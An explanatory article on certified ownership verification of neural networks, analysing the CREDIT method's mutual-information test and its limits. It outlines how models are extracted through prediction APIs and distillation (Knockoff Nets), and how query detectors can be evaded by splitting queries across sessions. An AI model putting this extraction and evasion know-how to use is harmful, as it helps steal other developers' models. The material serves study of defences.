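# Certified ownership verification of neural networks against model extraction

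## Model extraction and what an owner has to prove

Certified ownership verification is a way to show that someone copied a neural network, with a stated limit on the chance that the verdict is wrong. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the program does its task well. Companies have to pay for the data, computing power and skilled people that training requires, so they tend to keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API. An API is an interface that receives an input, such as a photograph, from a customer's software and returns an answer. This arrangement is called machine learning as a service.

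A customer who uses a neural network through an API never sees its weights, but can use enough of its answers to train a new network that behaves much like it. This is called model extraction, or model stealing, and in 2026 developers of large language models publicly accused competitors of it. An owner who suspects that a product copies their model will find this hard to prove, because two networks that do the same job well will agree on most inputs even if they were developed independently. The owner has to measure how similar the models are and justify a threshold above which similarity counts as copying. In *CREDIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first method to set that threshold with a mathematical guarantee against extraction.

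The target model is the owner's original. The defended model is the version of the target model that customers use, with some protection such as added noise. The suspect model is the one the owner believes to be a copy. It may be a surrogate, trained on the defended model's answers, or an independent model, made without using the owner's model or its answers.

### How a copy gets made

Some models are almost absurdly easy to copy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes d input numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b and squeezes the total into a probability:

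p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b. Each p that the API returns therefore gives the copier one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the constant), and about d + 1 random questions are enough to solve for the whole model. The researchers tested their attacks on models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they extracted an exact equivalent of a model trained on a data set of digits with 650 questions in 70 seconds. On BigML, they needed 4,013 questions to extract a decision tree, which cost between 40 cents and 20 dollars at BigML's prices at the time. When the API returned only the predicted class, the attacks needed up to a hundred times as many questions, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

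A copier usually trains an imitation of a large deep network instead of trying to recover its weights. The technique comes from knowledge distillation, a legitimate practice in which an engineer trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The teacher's probabilities contain more information than labels alone. For example, probabilities of 70% sparrow, 25% finch and 5% crow indicate which birds look alike as well as which bird this is likely to be.

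Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, turned distillation into an attack with two steps. First the copier collects a large pile of images, sends them to the API and stores each image with the probabilities that come back. The stored pairs form the transfer set. Then the copier takes a network that already has some general training on public images and trains it further on the transfer set, so as to minimise the cross-entropy

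−Σₖ pₖ · log qₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the served model gave to class k and qₖ is the probability that the copy gives to it. For a given image this sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities coincide, so training pushes the copy towards the original's answers.

Unlike an engineer doing ordinary distillation, the copier in *Knockoff Nets* has no access to the teacher's internals, its training data or the true labels, and does not know what the classes mean. The images the copier sends need not resemble the owner's training data, and the copy can have a different architecture (the layout of its layers) from the original. The simplest strategy is to send images at random. The copier can also learn along the way which categories of image draw useful answers, which reduces the number of queries needed in some settings. Orekondy and colleagues built what they describe as a reasonable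 copy of a popular commercial image-analysis API for as little as $30.

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) independently repeated the attack in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. They trained five image classifiers as victim models and queried each with 100,000 images from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs.

| Task of the original model | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
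|---|---|---|
| 256 categories of object | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| 200 species of bird | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| 5 classes of diabetic eye disease | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| 43 traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | 94.6% | 88.2% |

The bird result stands out because only 1% of the bird species appear among ImageNet's labels. The eye-disease copy is poor, so the attack does not work equally well on every task. Atli and colleagues also found that copies got worse when their architecture differed from the original's, when the API returned only the predicted class, and when the copier's images were less varied. Copies could get better when the copier had images of the same kind as the owner's training data, as a competitor in the same business realistically might.

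These attacks remain the usual test. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) runs Knockoff Nets alongside plain stealing through a prediction API, and Shen and colleagues test their method against distillation and the random-question version of Knockoff Nets. The idea also extends to language models. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) cite work in which researchers reproduced performance similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with minimal resources.

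### Preventing, detecting, proving

An owner can try to make the answers less useful to someone copying the model, for instance by rounding the probabilities, adding noise or returning only the top class. These measures aim to prevent extraction, but they also give honest customers worse answers.

An owner can also try to detect a copier from its queries. Atli and colleagues built a filter for this, a second classifier that sits in front of the API and separates images like those in the owner's training data from all others. It caught up to 99% of the Knockoff Nets queries. But the filter assumes that a copier will send a bird classifier many kinds of images, while ordinary customers will send only pictures of birds. If the copier has bird pictures too, the filter can't tell its queries from a customer's, and Atli and colleagues concede that no detector then available, including their own,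 applies. *Let Them Steal* (2026) adds that a copier can evade detection more easily by splitting its queries over many sessions, so that no single session looks odd, and that even detectors built to examine whole sessions remain vulnerable to this.

Ownership verification starts after other defences have failed, when a copy exists, perhaps on sale, and the owner wants evidence. *Let Them Steal* counts this lateness as a weakness of such methods, including CREDIT, because the copier has already finished training the copy by the time the owner recognises it. That is true, and verification does not undo the copying. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, treats prevention and verification as complements, since prevention makes extraction harder and the copy less valuable, while verification supplies evidence for a later legal claim. CREDIT adds noise to the served model,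 as a preventive defence might, but does so to make the later proof possible.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and embeddings

Evidence of copying comes in two main forms. One is a watermark, a secret behaviour that the owner deliberately trains into the model. For example, the owner might train an animal classifier to label any cat with a certain small pattern in the corner as a truck. An independently trained model is unlikely to make that mistake, so a suspect model that makes it was probably copied. Shen and colleagues object to watermarks partly because making the network learn something irrelevant to its task can reduce its accuracy. Extraction adds another difficulty. The copier trains a new model on the original's answers, and that model may not pick up the watermark if the copier never sends the original a cat with the pattern.

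A fingerprint is a trait the model already has, so the owner doesn't have to modify the model. The owner finds inputs on which the model's answers are unusual enough to identify it, then tests the suspect model on the same inputs. *FIT-Print* (2025) requires that a fingerprint carry over from the source model to models derived from it, and that independently trained models have distinctly different fingerprints. These requirements conflict, because a trait loose enough to survive copying is more likely to appear by chance in an independently trained model.

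Some fingerprints use the network's internal workings. A deep network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a late layer, shortly before the final answer, is called the input's embedding. In Shen and colleagues' implementation it has 1,024 numbers. The network tends to give similar embeddings to inputs that it treats alike, so the embeddings of a few hundred pictures show how it groups inputs. CREDIT builds on an earlier observation that a surrogate's embeddings tend to resemble the target's, even though the copier trained the surrogate only on the target's answers. CREDIT is therefore closer to a fingerprint than to a watermark, although the owner does alter the served model by adding noise.

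Whatever trait the owner picks, the procedure ends in much the same way, by comparing a score with a threshold. *LiteGuard* (2026) is typical in that its verifier gives the suspect model N chosen inputs, a small trained checker turns each output into a number between 0 and 1, and the average of the N numbers is the score. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the verdict is "pirated"; otherwise it is "independently trained". *IrisFP* (2026) groups its inputs into sets and measures how often the suspect's answers in each set match the expected ones. A set with enough matches counts as a hit, and enough hits lead to a verdict of piracy.

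### Two ways to be wrong

Such a verdict is a false alarm (type I error) if it labels an independent model a surrogate, and a missed detection (type II error) if it labels a surrogate independent. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed detections more common.

Researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen surrogate scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model. Suppose a method gives three surrogates the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three independent models the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The surrogates at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three independent models, and the surrogate at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The surrogate therefore scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5. A perfect method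 gets 1, which some papers, including CREDIT, write as 100.

An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the surrogates from the independent models in the test, but it does not specify that threshold. If the surrogates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the independent models score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the AUC is 1, yet an owner who had chosen a threshold of 0.95 beforehand would miss every surrogate. An owner with one suspect model and no labelled examples needs a threshold to compare the score with, and cannot get one from the AUC.

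### What the verifier gets to see

Methods also differ in how much of the suspect model they need. In descending order of access, a verifier may have:

- the weights, which make it possible to run the model privately and compute everything else on this list;
- the embeddings that the suspect model produces for inputs of the verifier's choice;
- the class probabilities, either all of them or only those of the top few classes;
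- only the final output, meaning a bare label or, for a language model, a piece of text.

Tramèr and colleagues call a model white-box if users can download it to run locally, and black-box if users can only query it. Their 2016 survey of commercial services found that those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned probabilities with their predictions. LiteGuard and IrisFP need only a model's outputs, so a verifier can test a suspect model with the same access as an ordinary customer.

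CREDIT needs the suspect model's embeddings, which is more access than the copier needed, since the copier could have worked from the original model's answers alone. A suspect who sells through an API has no commercial reason to expose embeddings, so the owner will need the suspect's cooperation, a court order or a copy of the weights before running the test.

### What CREDIT sets out to guarantee

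Shen and colleagues put the goal into a formal definition, their Definition 2.1. Let f be the target model, g the defended model and h the suspect model. Let V be the verification set, the inputs on which the verifier compares g and h, and write e_g(X) and e_h(X) for the embeddings that the two models give to those inputs. Let M be some measure of similarity between the two collections of embeddings. The defended model g achieves certified ownership verification if there is a threshold τ > 0 such that comparing M with τ correctly separates surrogates of g from independently trained models, with a probability of error of at most γ. The problem statement that follows the definition asks for a limit on both errors. Written out, that comes to two conditions:

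- False alarm: if h is independent, Pr[ M(e_h(X), e_g(X)) > τ ] ≤ γ.
- Missed detection: if h is a surrogate, Pr[ M(e_h(X), e_g(X)) ≤ τ ] ≤ γ.

The definition does not specify M. CREDIT uses mutual information for M, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

The definition requires only that a suitable τ exist, but an owner needs to know its value, so CREDIT also has to supply a formula for it. The definition also covers models obtained through "a bounded number of queries" to g, which is an upper limit, but the owner needs a lower one. Someone who trained a model on the answers to three queries has technically made a surrogate, yet no test could distinguish it from an independently trained model. Shen and colleagues do use a lower limit in their advice on deployment. When the query budget Q (the number of queries the copier is assumed to have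 made) is set to 5,000, the claim covers surrogates trained with at least 5,000 queries.

In CREDIT's proof, the probability comes from the sampling of verification inputs and the noise. The two models are fixed, so whether a suspect is a surrogate is not random. This means γ limits how often the test errs on a given model. It doesn't give the chance that an accused party is innocent, which also depends on how common copying is. If an owner tests 1,000 models, 10 of them surrogates, with γ at 1% for both errors, the test will catch about 10 surrogates and may falsely accuse about 10 of the 990 independent models. Half of the accusations could then be wrong even though the guarantee holds.

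"Certified" has several meanings in this field. In CREDIT, it refers to a limit on the probability of a wrong verdict. IPCert (Jiang, Fang and Gong, 2023) certifies that a watermark or fingerprint will still be recognisable after someone alters the model's weights, provided the alteration stays below a certain size. This helps against a thief who tampers with a stolen weights file, but not against someone who copies the model through an API, because the copier trains a separate network, perhaps with a different architecture, rather than slightly altering the original weights. Other schemes certify the history of the training, using a cryptographic proof or a record kept during training. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple ideas quickly broke earlier schemes of this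 type.

### Who counts as independent

Both conditions in the definition depend on which models count as independent, and those models can vary widely. Suppose the owner's model recognises 200 species of bird. A model that recognises traffic signs is independent of it, and so are a rival bird model trained on its maker's own photographs and another trained on the same public photographs as the owner's. None of their makers ever queried the owner's API. The second model would probably resemble the owner's more than the first does because it shares the task, and the third would probably resemble it even more because it also shares the data.

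The same verification method can look perfect or no better than chance, depending on which independent models it is tested against. In an invented example, the traffic-sign model scores 0.1, the rival model trained on the rival's own photographs scores 0.4, and the rival model trained on the public photographs scores 0.8. Two real surrogates score 0.9 and 0.75. If a researcher tests the method against only the first two independent models, both surrogates score higher than both of them, and the AUC is 1. If the researcher uses only the third, one surrogate scores above it and the other below, so the AUC is 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 makes no errors in the first test but wrongly flags the independent model in the second. Raising the threshold to 0.85 clears that model but misses the surrogate that scored 0.75.

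Dataset inference is a fingerprinting method that treats knowledge of the owner's training data as the sign of theft. *Holmes* (2025) recounts earlier studies showing that this method easily accuses an innocent model trained from scratch if its training data have a distribution similar to the owner's. Competitors in the same business will often have such data, and they are also the ones an owner is most likely to suspect.

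Shen and colleagues define an independent model as one that another owner trained entirely from scratch, on "unrelated datasets" and possibly with a different architecture. The traffic-sign model clearly fits this definition. It is unclear whether the model from the rival with their own bird photographs fits, because two sets of photographs of the same 200 species may not count as unrelated. The model from the rival who used the same public collection clearly does not fit.

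The words "from scratch" narrow CREDIT's definition of an independent model further. Practitioners often start from a public network already trained on general images and fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on their own task. Orekondy and colleagues and Atli and colleagues both made their victim models this way, starting from a network trained on ImageNet. If two honest companies fine-tune the same public network, their models will be alike partly because of that shared starting point. Read literally, Definition 2.1 does not cover a rival who fine-tuned that public network on the public bird photographs. The rival's model is not a surrogate, because its maker never used the owner's answers, and it is not independent in CREDIT's sense, because it was not trained from scratch. The limit γ therefore does not apply to the verdict on it.

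## Mutual information as a measure of likeness between models

Shen and colleagues take their similarity measure M, mutual information, from information theory. For random quantities U and V, it is

I(U;V) = E[ ln( p(U,V) / (p(U) · p(V)) ) ]

Here p(U,V) is the probability of a pair of values, and p(U) · p(V) is the probability the pair would have if U and V were independent. E is the average over all pairs, weighted by how often they occur. If U and V are independent, the two probabilities are equal, so every logarithm is 0 and so is the average. Any dependence makes the average positive, including kinds that a correlation coefficient misses. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat.

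### A calculation with two classifiers

Suppose two classifiers sort the same photographs into cats and dogs. Each answers "cat" half the time, and they give the same answer on 90% of the photographs. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Second answers "cat" | Second answers "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| First answers "cat" | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| First answers "dog" | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the classifiers were unrelated, each combination would have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The mutual information is therefore

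0.9 · ln(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 · ln(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

The same number follows from the formula I(U;V) = H(U) − H(U|V), which McAllester and Stratos (2018) use in their proofs in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. The entropy H(U) is the uncertainty about the first classifier's answer before the second's is known, and H(U|V) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The first classifier's two answers are equally likely at the start, so H(U) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. Once the second classifier has answered, there is a 10% chance that the first disagrees, so H(U|V) ≈ 0.325 nats. The difference is again 0.368 nats. Two such classifiers can share at most 0.693 nats, which happens when one answer always determines the other.

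### Agreement and distance

Counting how often two models give the same answer is simpler than computing mutual information, but agreement can be high even when the models are unrelated. Two fraud detectors that independently flag 5% of payments at random agree on 90.5% of payments, slightly more than the cat and dog classifiers do, yet their mutual information is zero. Conversely, if someone swaps the labels of a cat and dog classifier, it disagrees with the original on every photograph, but the mutual information is at its maximum.

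Agreement between models that are good at their task is also a poor guide to whether one was extracted from the other. *GrOVe* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2023) studied ownership verification for graph neural networks, which take a network of linked items as input. On the ACM data set, the surrogates agreed with the target on an average of 93.1% or 95.4% of items, depending on the type of extraction attack. The target was right on 90.6% of items and the independent models on 91.9%. Models with those accuracies can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so they must agree on at least 82.5% of items, and they could agree on as many as 98.7%. An independent model could therefore agree with the target either less or more often than a surrogate does.

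Likeness can also be measured by distance between embeddings. Shen and colleagues describe *GrOVe* as one of several fingerprinting methods that compare relative distances in embedding space, and they object that such methods need many example models to assess a suspect model.

Distance is also a weak measure when the two models come from different makers, because the order and scale of the numbers in a network's embedding are arbitrary. If an engineer shuffles an embedding's 1,024 numbers, doubles them and adjusts the next layer to match, the network gives exactly the same answers, but its embeddings are far from the old ones. And if one network's embeddings have 512 numbers and the other's have 1,024, we can't directly compute a distance between them.

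Mutual information avoids both problems. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger prove in *Estimating Mutual Information* that it stays the same under a smooth, invertible change to either quantity. Stretching a region of the embedding space divides the probability density there by some factor. That factor appears in both p(U,V) and p(U) · p(V), so it cancels in their ratio. The proof treats the two quantities separately, so they can have different lengths, and an owner can compare a ResNet with a VGG network (two common image classifier designs) without first aligning their internals.

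The cancellation is exact for the true mutual information but not for an estimate made from a limited number of inputs. Kraskov and colleagues found this with a distribution whose points are concentrated in a narrow region near the axes. Their estimator failed on the raw numbers but gave excellent results after they took logarithms, although the true mutual information was the same in both cases. A verifier could likewise get different estimates for the same two models, depending on how they scale the embeddings.

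### Estimating it from nearest neighbours

Nobody knows the probabilities p(U,V) for the embeddings of two neural networks, so a verifier has to estimate the mutual information from examples. Dividing the space into boxes and counting the examples in each is impractical when an embedding has 1,024 numbers. Cutting each number's range in half already makes 2^1024 boxes for each model, far more than the 1,000 verification inputs that Shen and colleagues use could fill.

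They use the KSG estimator instead, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004. It works from distances between examples and goes as follows.

1. Run n inputs through both models. Input i gives a pair of embeddings, xᵢ from the suspect model and yᵢ from the defended model.
2. Take the distance between two pairs to be the larger of the distance between their x's and the distance between their y's. Two inputs are then close only if both models treat them alike.
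3. For each input i, find the k-th nearest other pair, where k is a small number such as 3, and record its distance εᵢ.
4. Ignore the defended model and count how many other inputs have a suspect embedding closer than εᵢ to xᵢ. Call this nₓ(i). Then ignore the suspect model and count n_y(i) in the same way.
5. Put the counts into the formula

Î = ψ(k) + ψ(n) − (1/n) · Σᵢ [ ψ(nₓ(i) + 1) + ψ(n_y(i) + 1) ]

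The symbol ψ denotes the digamma function, which nearly equals the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects for the imprecision of small counts.

Suppose that n = 1,000 and k = 3, and that 50 inputs, or 5%, lie within the radius around some input in the suspect's space, and 50 in the defended model's space. If the models were unrelated, about 5% of 5% of the inputs, or 2.5, would lie within the radius in both spaces. The radius was set to reach the third such input, so the overlap is about what chance would produce, and this input contributes −0.01 nats to the average. If the counts were only 9 and 9, chance would put fewer than 0.1 inputs in the overlap, yet the third neighbour would still be there. This would mean that the two models place the same inputs close together, and the contribution would be 3.33 nats.

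The formula comes from the identity I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). Kraskov and colleagues start from an older estimator of entropy, which uses a ball centred on each point and just large enough to reach its k-th neighbour. On average, the logarithm of the probability inside that ball is ψ(k) − ψ(n), whatever the distribution. If the density is constant inside the ball, dividing the probability by the ball's volume gives the density, and the entropy follows from the densities.

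The KSG estimator uses the radius from the joint space in the separate spaces too, and lets the number of neighbours vary. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) describes this as using a different k at every point. The volumes then cancel, leaving only the counts. The number of dimensions also drops out of the formula, though it still affects the distances used to get the counts. If the three entropies were instead estimated separately with the same k, the ball would be larger in the joint space than in the separate spaces, and, as *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) explains, the errors would probably not cancel.

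### The values that CREDIT measured

Shen and colleagues report the estimate for an independent model at four settings of k, each averaged over repeated trials:

| k | Estimated mutual information (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0492 | 0.0028 |
| 5 | 0.0422 | 0.0021 |
| 7 | 0.0402 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.0470 | 0.0025 |

The reported mutual information for a surrogate with 73.22% accuracy is 2.2887 nats, roughly fifty times as much. On a small language task with Word2Vec, a model that turns words into lists of numbers, the reported figure is 1.2331 nats, so the level for a copy depends a good deal on the kind of model.

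They conclude from the table that the estimator is stable and that k does not need careful tuning. The readings vary little compared with the gap to the surrogate. But an estimator that is always too low by the same amount would look just as stable, so the table can't show whether 0.05 is right. A test of the estimator's accuracy would use artificial embeddings of the same size whose mutual information is known.

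The readings are also 15 to 20 standard deviations above zero. Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimate for unrelated quantities was zero, apart from random fluctuation, in every case they tried, although they could not prove it. If that holds for embeddings of this size, the independent model and the target had something in common, though very little.

The comparison between 0.05 and 2.29 is limited because Shen and colleagues do not name the data set behind either number. They also measured the independent model against the target model, whereas an actual verdict depends on a comparison with the defended model. That comparison would not raise the independent model's true mutual information, because the added noise can only reduce it. The kind of independent model they tested matters more than either limitation.

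### Two honest classifiers for one task

Two models' embeddings of the same picture share information simply because the picture is the same. Without added noise, a network gives practically every picture its own embedding, so one model's embedding is in principle enough to identify the picture, and the picture determines the other model's embedding. CIFAR-10, one of the data sets in CREDIT's experiments, has 10,000 test pictures. For a picture drawn at random from these, the true mutual information between two such networks' embeddings would be ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, regardless of who trained the networks and on what.

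Noise blurs the fine detail that distinguishes one photograph of a horse from another. It must preserve most of the information about the class, however, because the defended ResNet in CREDIT's experiments still classifies 94.67% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If a rival trains a good classifier for the same ten classes without copying, its embeddings will also contain the class. This shared information sets a lower bound on the mutual information between the two models. The bound follows easily from two textbook inequalities, but Shen and colleagues do not calculate it.

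The data processing inequality says that computing something from an embedding cannot add information. Each model computes its predicted class from its embedding, so the models' embeddings share at least as much information as their predicted classes do. McAllester and Stratos give a closely related result, that the mutual information of two continuous quantities is the largest value obtained from sorting each of them into bins. Predicting a class is one way to sort embeddings into bins.

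The second is Fano's inequality. Let p be the share of pictures on which the two models predict different classes. Someone who knows the rival's prediction and wants the defended model's has to find out whether the two agree, which is an uncertainty of at most

h(p) = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

and, in the share p of cases where they don't, which of the nine other classes it is, an uncertainty of at most ln 9. If the defended model uses its ten classes equally often, the uncertainty before hearing the rival's prediction was ln 10. Subtracting what is left from what was there at the start gives

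I ≥ ln 10 − h(p) − p · ln 9

The models can only disagree when at least one of them is wrong, so p is at most the sum of their error rates. For the rival, take the 95.70% accuracy of the ResNet that Shen and colleagues trained without any defence, since a competent competitor could match it. Then p ≤ 0.0533 + 0.0430 = 0.0963. At that value h(p) is about 0.317 and p · ln 9 about 0.212, so

I ≥ 2.303 − 0.317 − 0.212 ≈ 1.77 nats

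The lower bound on mutual information drops by at most 0.03 nats if the defended model's predictions are not spread evenly over the classes, and it rises if the two models disagree less often. So a rival's model built without querying the defended model shares at least 1.7 nats with it, about 35 times the 0.05 nats that Shen and colleagues measured for their independent model.

The same calculation gives a smaller lower bound for a poor copy. A surrogate with 73.22% accuracy on this task could disagree with the defended model on up to 32% of pictures, in which case the formula guarantees only 0.97 nats. The actual value may be higher, since a surrogate may well share much more than the predicted class with the model it imitates. But the definition of mutual information does not ensure that a bad copy scores higher than a good model from an honest competitor.

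### Why the measured value is so low

One explanation for the 0.05 is that the independent model was not a rival in this sense. CREDIT's definition of independence requires unrelated training data, whereas the floor of 1.77 nats applies only to a model that classifies the same ten classes well. The embeddings of a network trained on something else might carry little information about those classes, but it would be odd for them to carry almost none. Engineers can fine-tune a network trained on ImageNet to recognise birds or eye disease because its embeddings already carry useful information about pictures it was not trained for.

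The other explanation is that the estimate is too low. Shen and colleagues use 1,000 inputs, fewer than the 1,024 coordinates in each of the two embeddings. In so many dimensions, the nearest neighbour is often not much closer than a random point. The balls in the KSG method therefore cover a large part of the data, which makes the assumption of constant density inside them doubtful. Kraskov and colleagues present two versions of their formula and prefer the second in very high dimensions because the first, which CREDIT uses, has larger systematic errors there. However, a trained network's embeddings tend to lie close to a surface with far fewer than 1,024 dimensions, which would make the problem milder.

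An idealised case suggests that underestimation alone would not turn 1.77 into 0.05. Suppose two independently trained models sort 1,000 pictures into the same ten tight clusters of 100, one for each class, but their arrangements within the clusters are unrelated. The true mutual information is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. Each picture's nearest neighbours are in its own cluster, so the estimator effectively searches among 100 pictures instead of 1,000. It finds no dependence within the cluster and returns ψ(1000) − ψ(100) ≈ 2.31 nats, which is very close to the true value. High dimension does not spoil this estimate as long as the clusters stay well apart, and the late layers of an accurate classifier usually do separate its classes. If the independent model had been an accurate classifier for the target's own task, the estimator would probably have detected the shared class structure. The low reading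 is therefore more likely due to unrelated training data, perhaps with some underestimation as well.

The surrogate's mutual information of 2.2887 nats is also close to ln 10. This may be a coincidence, because a model that is wrong on more than a quarter of its inputs does not share ten clean clusters with an accurate target, and the task may not have had ten classes. But an owner would want to know whether the value reflects something specific to their model or only the ten classes that any competitor would also learn. Measuring models trained independently for the same task would settle this.

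### How much an estimate can support

The KSG estimator is especially inaccurate when two variables are strongly dependent. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, trace this to the assumption that density is constant within the box around a point and its neighbours. When one variable nearly determines the other, the points in the joint space lie along a thin line or sheet, so the box is mostly empty. The estimator therefore underestimates the density along the line or sheet, and so underestimates the mutual information.

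Gao and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the true mutual information. In their example, X is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus a small random amount. As that amount shrinks towards zero, the true mutual information and the number of examples needed both grow without limit. They propose a correction that fits a small rotated box to the neighbours, so that it follows the line or sheet more closely. In their tests with 5,000 examples, the corrected estimate kept rising as the dependence grew stronger, while the plain KSG estimate levelled off.

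Their proof uses the fact that an input's k nearest neighbours in the joint space are also near it in each separate space. The counts therefore can't fall below a minimum, and the estimate can't rise above ψ(n) − ψ(k). For 1,000 inputs, that limit is about 6.0 nats when k = 3 and 4.7 when k = 10. The surrogate's estimate of 2.29 nats is well below both, so the limit did not distort it directly. However, the estimator could never return the 9.2 nats that two noise-free networks share on CIFAR-10's test images, and a threshold above 6 nats would clear every suspect, however closely it copied the original.

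Gao and colleagues say that the flaw is not particularly troubling when the aim is only to tell whether two quantities are related at all. It matters when the task is to pick out the strongest of many strong relationships. An owner therefore has a harder task comparing a suspect model with competitors' models in the same business than comparing it with a traffic-sign classifier.

McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on any method that takes N examples and returns, with 99% confidence, a lower bound on the true mutual information, whatever the distribution. Such a bound would be ideal evidence for an owner, who needs to show that the mutual information is at least a certain amount, but it will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5. By analogy, someone who draws 1,000 cards from a deck with many millions of different cards will probably see no card twice, and so can't tell that deck from an endless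 one. A reliable lower bound must therefore hold for the smaller deck, which contains less information. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that, as a consequence, a high-confidence lower bound requires a number of examples exponential in the mutual information.

With 1,000 inputs the limit is about 18.8 nats, so the theorem does not rule out a proof that a suspect shares at least 2.29 nats with the defended model. But a KSG estimate does not prove this. Kraskov and colleagues write that for their estimates "any justification ultimately relies on numerics", and their higher-dimensional tests used 50,000 examples drawn from Gaussian distributions. Shen and colleagues' error bound limits how far the estimate can be from its own average, which differs from the true mutual information if the estimator is biased.

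## The noise added to the protected model and the ceiling it sets

An estimate of mutual information is easier to interpret if the true value has a known maximum. The mutual information between two noise-free networks has no useful maximum, because it grows without limit as the set of pictures grows, from 9.2 nats for a picture drawn from 10,000 to 13.8 for one drawn from a million. Shen and colleagues create a maximum, called the ceiling, β, by adding random noise to the target model's embeddings. The model with this noise added is called the defended model.

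### The Gaussian mechanism

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have diabetes. Someone who knows every patient's diagnosis but one can work out the last from the total. Adding a random number to the total makes this calculation unreliable. The noise has to be large compared with the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one patient's record can change the answer. For a count, Δ is 1. The Gaussian mechanism draws the noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the protection depends on the ratio of Δ to σ.

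CREDIT applies this to an embedding instead of a count:

e_g(x) = e_f(x) + Z

Here e_f(x) is the target model's embedding of input x, a list of d = 1,024 numbers. Z is the noise, with a separate random number of mean 0 and standard deviation σ for each number in the embedding. In the hospital example, Δ compares two data sets that differ in one patient's record. A single picture is like a data set with one record, so Δ becomes the greatest distance between the clean embeddings of any two pictures.

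Shen and colleagues introduce the mechanism through the usual two-parameter definition of differential privacy. Under this definition, swapping one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. For ε below 1, they give the condition σ ≥ Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. With Δ = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ would have to exceed 4.8. They recommend σ = 0.27, so unless Δ is very small, CREDIT's noise is far too weak to provide this kind of privacy. CREDIT doesn't require it, because the noise is meant to limit mutual information.

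According to *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), the two-parameter definition does not bound mutual information when the inputs are unrestricted. The allowance δ permits a small chance of revealing the input completely, and an unrestricted input can contain any amount of information. CREDIT's ceiling comes instead from *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016), which uses a definition that does limit mutual information.

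### Why noise sets a ceiling

Shen and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 concerns n independent inputs, written together as X. For any model whose embeddings e(X) are independent of the noise Z once the inputs are known,

I(e(X); e_g(X)) ≤ β = nΔ² / (2σ²)

The proof has four steps.

1. Take two inputs, x and x′. Their noisy embeddings come from two Gaussian clouds of the same width, with centres at most Δ apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different the clouds are. It is the average of ln(p(y|x) / p(y|x′)) over points y from the first cloud. For two such clouds it equals the squared distance between the centres divided by 2σ², so it is at most Δ²/(2σ²).
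2. The mutual information between an input and its noisy embedding is the average divergence between that input's cloud and the mixture of all inputs' clouds. The divergence from a mixture is never more than the average divergence from its parts, so this mutual information is also at most Δ²/(2σ²).
3. If n independent inputs each get their own noise, their mutual information adds up to at most nΔ²/(2σ²).
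4. The suspect model computes its embeddings from the inputs without seeing the noise. By the data processing inequality, they can't contain more information about the noisy embeddings than the inputs do.

Shen and colleagues write out the fourth step and rely on Bun and Steinke for the limit in the first three steps. For n = 1, Δ = 1 and σ = 0.27, the ceiling is 1 / (2 · 0.0729) ≈ 6.9 nats.

### The missing values of n and Δ

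Shen and colleagues report σ, but neither their paper nor their conference slides give the n or Δ used to calculate their ceiling. The ceiling depends heavily on both values.

In Bun and Steinke's work, n is the number of records that go into a single published answer. In CREDIT, each picture has its own noisy embedding, so the ceiling for one picture uses n = 1. Setting n = 1,000 gives a ceiling for the whole verification set, about 6,860 nats in the example above. The KSG estimator treats the 1,000 pictures as examples of the same relationship and estimates the mutual information for one picture, so its result should be compared with the ceiling for n = 1. An owner who used n = 1,000 would compare an estimate that can't exceed about 6 nats with a ceiling a thousand times too high.

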